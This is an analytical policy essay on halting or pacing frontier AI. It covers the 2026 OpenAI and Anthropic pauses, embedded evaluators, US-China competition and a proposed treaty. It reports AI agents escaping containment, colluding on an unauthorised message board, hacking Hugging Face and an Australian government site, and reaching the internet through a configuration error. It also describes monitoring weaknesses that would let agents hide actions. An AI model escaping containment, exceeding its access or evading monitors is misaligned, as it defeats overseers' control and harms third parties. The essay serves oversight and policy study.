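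Auditors can count chip-hours more easily than they can assess hidden misalignment. But Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game, and Larsen and Dean admit that "capabilities" work has no clear definition. For instance, research on making a model follow instructions reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capability toward the cap, which closes a loophole but also limits some valuable safety research.

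### Would a halt protect the leading companies?

Some critics suspect that large developers want rules that keep out competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture". A slowdown could suit leading developers, since they would spend less on research while their existing models kept earning money. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht adds that a cynic would point out that Meta is better at selling average products than at making breakthroughs.

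However, a limit on the most capable models also holds back the leading company, while smaller companies can keep catching up. ARI's spending threshold would exempt most of those smaller companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

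The more serious danger is that developers will capture the assessors. A private auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income will hesitate to stop that developer's best product. ARI would have developers pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, cap how much of an auditor's revenue can come from any one company, rotate the examiners, and restrict staff moves between auditors and developers. The government would keep the final decision.

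A voluntary halt could help the least careful companies. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post; Decker says his views are independent.) Irving replies that a company can pause on condition that others follow, move its researchers to alignment and products in the meantime, and resume training if nobody joins it. A law that bound every American developer would remove most of this problem within the United States, but it would not cover developers in China.

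### Lost benefits

A halt also delays medicines and other benefits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year and a halt delays this by one year. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save more lives on average than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 1 in 8,000.

That calculation assumes that progress resumes after a halt. wolajacy (2026), in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that it might not. AI advances quickly because of heavy investment, and if a pause drove investors away, progress would be hard to restart. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a halt led to a century without advanced AI, the expected loss would be 10 million lives, and the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 800 to be worthwhile.

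Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. She considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. Her argument is convincing for anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several per cent, but much less so for Decker, who sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Regulators still have a reason to prefer halts with clear conditions for ending, since investors can wait out a delay more easily if they know what would end it.

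### A burst of progress afterwards

Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Chips and research ideas accumulate during a halt, and developers can use them all at once when it ends. If computing power and efficiency each tripled during a one-year halt on large training runs, the first run afterwards could be nine times the effective scale of the last run before it. Testers would then have to assess, in a single model, new abilities that would otherwise have been spread over several.

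A regulator could limit each new run to twice the effective scale of the last, with tests and a decision in between. The developer would then need four runs to use up the ninefold increase. The halt could also cover research into better training methods, as Larsen and Dean's cap partly does. Chips would still accumulate, but companies could use them to serve customers.

### Reasons not to look for danger

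If a company must halt its work when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Westover worries that halts based on safety cases would discourage developers from running the tests in which a model is most likely to misbehave, such as hacking exercises. The public would then know less about what the models can do and might feel safer than it should.

ARI would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. That protects the company from a fine, but it would still have an incentive to skip tests or hide results, because a halt may cost far more than any fine. The government would do better to run the tests itself, protect whistleblowers and treat a missing test as a failed one. A company that skipped the hacking exercise would then have to stop, just as if its model had shown a dangerous ability to hack.

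A fixed waiting period avoids the problem almost entirely. The company has to wait regardless of its test results, so it gains nothing by testing badly. This is a good reason to combine a speed limit on every major new model with stricter halts for the models that worry examiners most.

### Is pacing too weak?

Some critics consider all of this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 was closer, and that the only safe course is to stop the car. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, waiting 14 days for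 each would total 84 days.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Westover's stopgap is also much stricter than Amodei's. It could bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cut the computing power they use for it to zero or to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

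Amodei considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks today's models provide excellent evidence of how alignment goes wrong, and that studying them for a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

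Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control systems far more capable than today's, and neither side can prove its answer. A law could allow for both views by starting with a wait of several months and requiring the agency to lengthen it unless developers showed specific progress, such as monitoring that catches a set share of planted sabotage. The companies would then bear the burden if Amodei turned out to be too optimistic. This wouldn't satisfy Häggström, because development would still be under way when the agency discovered that more time was needed.

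## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026?

OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August 2026 and again in September. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model and put two other limits on its work. No law required these steps, so they show how companies behave when they design a halt themselves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of what happened goes back to July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

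A source told Axios that the incident began a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling up safely (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In one case, an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The Australian authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

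| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools | Attempts by AI agents to break out of the new containment, as a test | 20 September to 1 October |
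| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model | 14 days after training |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Sales of current models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic's release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

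### OpenAI's two weeks in August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a limited version of this work fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. In early August, members of its technical staff mentioned at a security conference that the company was slowing its testing, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. OpenAI did not announce the two-week pause in reinforcement learning until 18 August, and it described the pause in the past tense.

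The main change was to monitoring, which until then had not covered every training run that used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. (Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, and adds that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool.)

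OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold pending more evidence of alignment, but didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

Anthropic had taken the opposite view a few days earlier. On 14 August it argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that neither company was stopping and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

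### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

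OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models and announced the pause at the end of that week. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Before resuming, OpenAI planned to check its fixes and run more attack tests. It would not resume training the model that had reached the internet, but would start a new run with better alignment methods.

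During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Training resumed on 1 October in environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Outsiders could confirm that flaw because Brotli's maintainers published a record of it and released corrected versions.

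Outsiders had much less evidence about the rest. OpenAI resumed training 22 days before announcing it on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported that they had not verified the fixes.

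In November OpenAI said it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). The 35 seconds are not directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because they are counted from when a person or the monitoring system gives the order, and most of the September delay came before anyone gave one.

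### Anthropic's steps in November

Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's limits. He said he wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

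The company had also moved dozens of people from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, largely with its own models. Moving people is a more convincing sign of slowing down than a delay alone, because a company that only postponed a training run could use the time to prepare a bigger one.

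The 14-day wait may have little effect on Anthropic at first. It starts only when a model that advances the frontier finishes training, and the next one won't begin pretraining until January at the earliest. Further training of an existing model could start the wait sooner. The release hold also came only weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2, so the company had a new product to sell during the hold.

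Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a new model. But customers can't see when pretraining starts or which model the company's researchers are using, so someone with access inside the company has to check those two promises.

### Rules or executives' decisions?

OpenAI's August pause came closest to following a written threshold, the Critical level in its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in hacking and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran Astra with tools. The threshold therefore affected how OpenAI used Astra more than three weeks before the company confirmed the rating.

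But the rule was only one reason for the pause. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which the framework's thresholds don't cover because they concern capabilities, not incidents. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", a standard that leaves much to executives' judgment.

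The September pause followed a containment failure, and no published capability threshold required it. No rule required Anthropic to act in November either, since crossing its automated-research threshold doesn't automatically require a halt. Amodei called the new steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outsiders also can't be sure they know all of an executive's reasons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, the weekend before Amodei's essay, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery may have influenced Amodei, but it doesn't contradict him, because a discovery isn't an incident.

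Discretion lets executives respond to events nobody wrote a rule for, but its weakness was visible in August. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, and one company paused while the other decided it didn't need to. The incidents differed in scale, so both decisions may have been right, but without a shared threshold nobody could show that either company had applied the correct test.

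### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei based the idea on bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks to watch how they manage risk.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model alone. (Apollo Research has an interest here, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.)

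Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

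On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The agreements also came too late for anyone to use them to observe the August or September pause.

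Evaluators with full access could verify several of the promises. They could check computing job records to see whether pretraining had started, and a new model's logs to see whether researchers used it for capability work during the 14 days. They could also ask staff whether an alert had gone unanswered. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators to follow the decisions behind a model and report incidents.

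Outside reviewers can't establish that a model is safe if the science doesn't allow anyone to. They also have too much to read. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review, which would take six people about 13 years of working days if each read one a minute for eight hours a day. They therefore have to rely on samples and automated review, perhaps by the company's own models. Giving outsiders access can also create risks. Meta's incident in the summer happened because an outside testing company had set something up wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

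Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison with banks is misleading because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit.

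Gyges wrote this in mid-September, before METR's team started working inside Anthropic. A month later, METR published a review that called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR could report that Anthropic had broken its 14-day promise but could not force the company to keep it. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

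### How much do the pauses prove?

Supporters of pacing can point out that pausing did not ruin any company. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the August pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. The pauses also led to improvements, including offline training, wider monitoring and fixes for previously unknown flaws.

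However, share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic had stressed that customers would keep its current models. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei considers six weeks a long delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead.

A joint pause would spread that burden, but it's harder to arrange. Altman discussed one with OpenAI's staff in September, and Siddiqui thought rivals might struggle to agree. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can also face antitrust claims. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by late September.

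The critics have the stronger argument about who controls a pause. Each company decided what to stop, when its fixes were good enough, and when to tell the public. OpenAI's August improvements didn't prevent another escape a month later, so either the two-week pause was too short or the company was fixing the wrong things.

Both OpenAI pauses also dealt with problems that were fairly easy to fix. Engineers can find a hole in a network, close it and test the repair within days. They have no comparable way to repair a model that hides its intentions, and a pause for that reason might last months with no clear sign of progress. Anthropic's delay is closer to this harder case because it is partly meant to improve alignment before anything goes wrong. In January, Amodei will have to decide whether he is satisfied. METR's staff will be able to judge that decision much better if Anthropic has written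 down beforehand what would satisfy him.

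## Could a halt hold if other countries carried on?

The most common objection to a halt is that it would let another country take the lead. The argument is that China won't stop if American developers do, that Chinese developers are close behind, and that falling behind them would be worse than the danger the halt avoids. The objection is sound only if all three claims are true, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

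### Would China stop too?

Neither the US nor China has offered to slow down. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described talks with China about testing models and reporting incidents, but the talks involve no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

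That suggests neither country will stop first, but it's little help in predicting what China would do if the United States did stop. Lifland and colleagues think China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. China's chatbot rules show that it isn't opposed to controls, though the rules are mostly about content.

The belief that rivals won't stop can also be self-fulfilling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, nobody stops, even if most would prefer a joint halt.

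### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models look contradictory. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. But Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and always by at least four.

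These figures can all be right, because a small gap in scores can correspond to a long gap in time. Two models that score 50 and 73 per cent on a hard benchmark might score 95 and 98 per cent on a much easier one, and so look almost equal.

For a halt, the gap in months matters more, because it determines how soon a follower could catch up. But it is hard to measure because, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models in jumps, so two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, but three if measured from the July one. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores, which here would give a gap of about six months.

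Models that anyone can download are close behind too. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that pattern holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available for download about four months later. A halt at the leading company could prevent the next dangerous ability, but the company's safeguards against the existing one would protect the public only until then, unless the companies that publish weights also held back.

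So the claim that followers are close behind is largely correct.

### Followers who copy the leader

Followers might not be able to keep up their pace alone, even if they are only a short way behind. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts don't think distillation alone explains the narrowing gap, because Chinese developers have also become more efficient.

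Lifland and colleagues estimate the American lead at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Chinese companies would then have no newer American models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. If the lead is six months, taking a year to close it implies that Chinese developers would advance at about half their present speed without American progress. If copying accounts for only a quarter of their speed, they would need eight months instead of twelve. Outsiders can't measure that share well, so the one-year estimate is a rough guess.

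Followers can also steal a model. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so if those companies race to build superhuman AI, China might get the same abilities almost immediately. A company that slowed down and used the time to protect its model weights could end up with a longer lead.

Chips limit Chinese developers as well. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, and that China's own chip industry was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has a reason to say that American export controls work. The Commerce Department had just tightened those controls to cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

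### Is falling behind worse than the risk?

Bessent argues that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use, is to keep its lead. The argument is serious for hacking and military uses, since a country with much weaker models might be unable to protect its own networks.

It is less convincing for loss of control. A model that escapes its developer is dangerous to both countries, whichever one built it, so winning the race offers no protection if the winner can't control the model. But this also counts against halting alone, because if China carried on and lost control of a model, the American halt would have delayed the disaster without preventing it.

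Weighing these dangers takes a comparison. A slowdown is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of catastrophe > rise in the chance that a rival leads × how bad that would be, as a share of the catastrophe

Lifland and colleagues give an example, with heavy caveats, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Strict risk limits lower this by 35 percentage points, to about 40 per cent, while the United States stays ahead of China. Someone might think the slowdown would make a Chinese lead 30 points more likely, and that such a lead would be half as bad as a takeover. That harm is equivalent to 15 points of takeover risk, so the slowdown is still clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for someone who shares this view of China but thinks the slowdown would only cut the risk of takeover from 4 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 2 points. People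 who agree about China can therefore disagree about a halt because they estimate the takeover risk differently.

The next table shows how long a halt might last before somebody outside it caught up.

| Who stops | Who catches up | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | China | About six months (Scher and colleagues) or a year (Lifland and colleagues) |
| The United States and China | The next closest developer elsewhere | Probably a couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |
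| Nearly every country | Nobody, if the checks work | Years, possibly decades (both) |

On these estimates, the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would be at least as long as the entire American lead. A country can use its lead for safety only once, but it doesn't have to use all of it. Lifland and colleagues point out that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That would require good intelligence about unreleased Chinese models, and the plan could fail if restarting took longer than expected.

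### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A halt longer than about a year therefore needs an agreement with China. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades, but would let people keep using today's AI.

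The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. They would press other countries to join by offering security and access to computing power, or by imposing sanctions. The treaty would regulate training runs by size:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** unrestricted.

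The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The members could change the limit later.

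Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Secrets could leak through inspections. The treaty would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present race does. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

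Their case depends on how likely extinction is. They consider even a 10 per cent chance unacceptable and argue that other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks, which is true of aviation and nuclear power. A reader who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 could accept all their claims about verification and still think a halt would sacrifice far too much.

### Checking that nobody cheats

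Neither country would trust the other's word, so the treaty relies on finding and watching chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The coalition could record each new chip as it left the factory. Governments would find existing chips by requiring owners to report them and by using sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers, electricity data and inspections of suspicious sites.

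Inspectors would then have to establish whether the chips were running existing models for customers, which would be allowed, or training new ones, which might not be. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the data centres. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the checking, so fewer inspections would be needed. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

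The limit is so low so that someone cheating with one small hidden site could not come close to the banned total of 10²⁴ operations in a reasonable time. By a rough calculation, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that total.

More efficient training weakens this check. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²² in two years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 50 days. A treaty based on compute would have to keep lowering its limits, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

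Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on better training methods. If the ban worked, efficiency would improve much more slowly. But the research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check, because researchers can test many ideas with a few chips, and electricity readings don't reveal a new algorithm.

Outside evaluators could help, as they do inside American companies, but Lifland and colleagues expect the United States and China to have trouble agreeing on who the evaluators should be. The two governments might also need deeper access than a domestic regulator would. If they needed a halt before these checks were ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because it is easier to verify that a data centre is off than that a running one is only serving customers.

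Unused chips would also pile up during a long agreement, so whichever country left first would gain an advantage. To deter countries from leaving, Lifland and colleagues have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear strategy.

### What governments have agreed so far

No international agreement in force limits how capable a model may be.

| Arrangement | What participants have agreed | What is missing |
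|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Joint statements and, in Seoul, an intention to identify thresholds for severe risks | The thresholds |
| Network of government testing bodies | To share and compare evaluation methods | China, which was not a founding member, and any power over developers |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for incidents | Published rules on what to report and what happens next |
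| World AI Cooperation Organization | To found a body whose purposes include promoting safe AI | A safety standard |
| Britain's proposed G20 compact | Nothing yet | Agreement by other governments |

The United States and China agreed on the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes it as a "communication channel for AI-related incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence". Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

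In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American agent got past the restrictions on a Chinese ministry's website, as one did in Australia in June, Washington could send a warning only if the company had noticed and told the government, and officials thought the incident serious enough for an alert. Without a warning, China might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

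The channel is still valuable for that reason, even though it wouldn't slow anyone down. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and the accusations of theft. Governments may also accept inspections more readily after exchanging accurate warnings for a few years.

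When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This is the closest the two countries have come to a red line, meaning something that nobody may do whatever the benefits. But Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance, and the agreement wouldn't affect how a company trains a model. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures had called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they had not done so.

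#### Britain's Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that G20 members agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

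These are aims, and nobody could yet test a model against them. The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December. If those standards include a measurable threshold, such as a minimum share of rule-breaking that monitors must catch, the compact could go further than anything the summits have produced.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, which may be difficult to get. In September, Stan's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain could partly avoid that objection by giving the work to existing institutes.

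Britain also plans to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies conflicting rules. But if the G20 talks fail, Britain will have spent another year without an agreement or a law.

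### Agreeing in advance how to respond

Short of a halt, developers and governments could coordinate on what each would do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens when prevention fails. For example, no framework explains what everyone should do if a model copies itself out of a company but can't improve itself, so the people involved might first discuss this during a real crisis.

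Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan that specified what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. In the case of the escaped model, it might find that the developer was counting on cloud providers to close the accounts the model was using, while the cloud providers were waiting for a court order.

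International health rules already require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common vocabulary for nuclear incidents. The US-China channel has no public equivalent of either.

The registry might also make halts easier to arrange. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people were much less willing to contribute when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was. This is partly because each person becomes less sure that the others will act. A company that could read its rivals' plans to stop would have less reason to fear stopping alone.

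Companies have reasons to refuse to file a precise plan, since it would limit their freedom and reveal how they weigh safety against profit. They could also file plans they didn't intend to follow. Mengesha suggests making them post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. That would work within one country, but no authority could collect the bond from a foreign government.

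### What can a country without a frontier developer do?

Most governments can't halt a training run, but they can set safety conditions for access to their markets, preferably together with their neighbours, as EU members do.

In many countries, a government can set conditions on the AI systems it buys without passing a new law. A health ministry, for example, could require the developer to provide results from an outside evaluator, report serious incidents within a fixed number of days and give notice before a major update. If ten ministries used the same contract terms, the developer could prepare the evidence once, and each ministry would be more likely to get it.

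Countries can share the work of testing too. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that have only a few specialists. Those governments could contribute tests of their own, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in their languages as in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Twi is unsafe for everyone, because people anywhere can translate the request.

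Some countries without a frontier developer control things that developers need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Any system for tracking chips would depend on their cooperation, which gives them a strong claim to help write its rules. A country that hosts large data centres could require the operators to report who rents their computing power and how much training they do with it. A domestic regulator could use those records now, and treaty inspectors could use them later.
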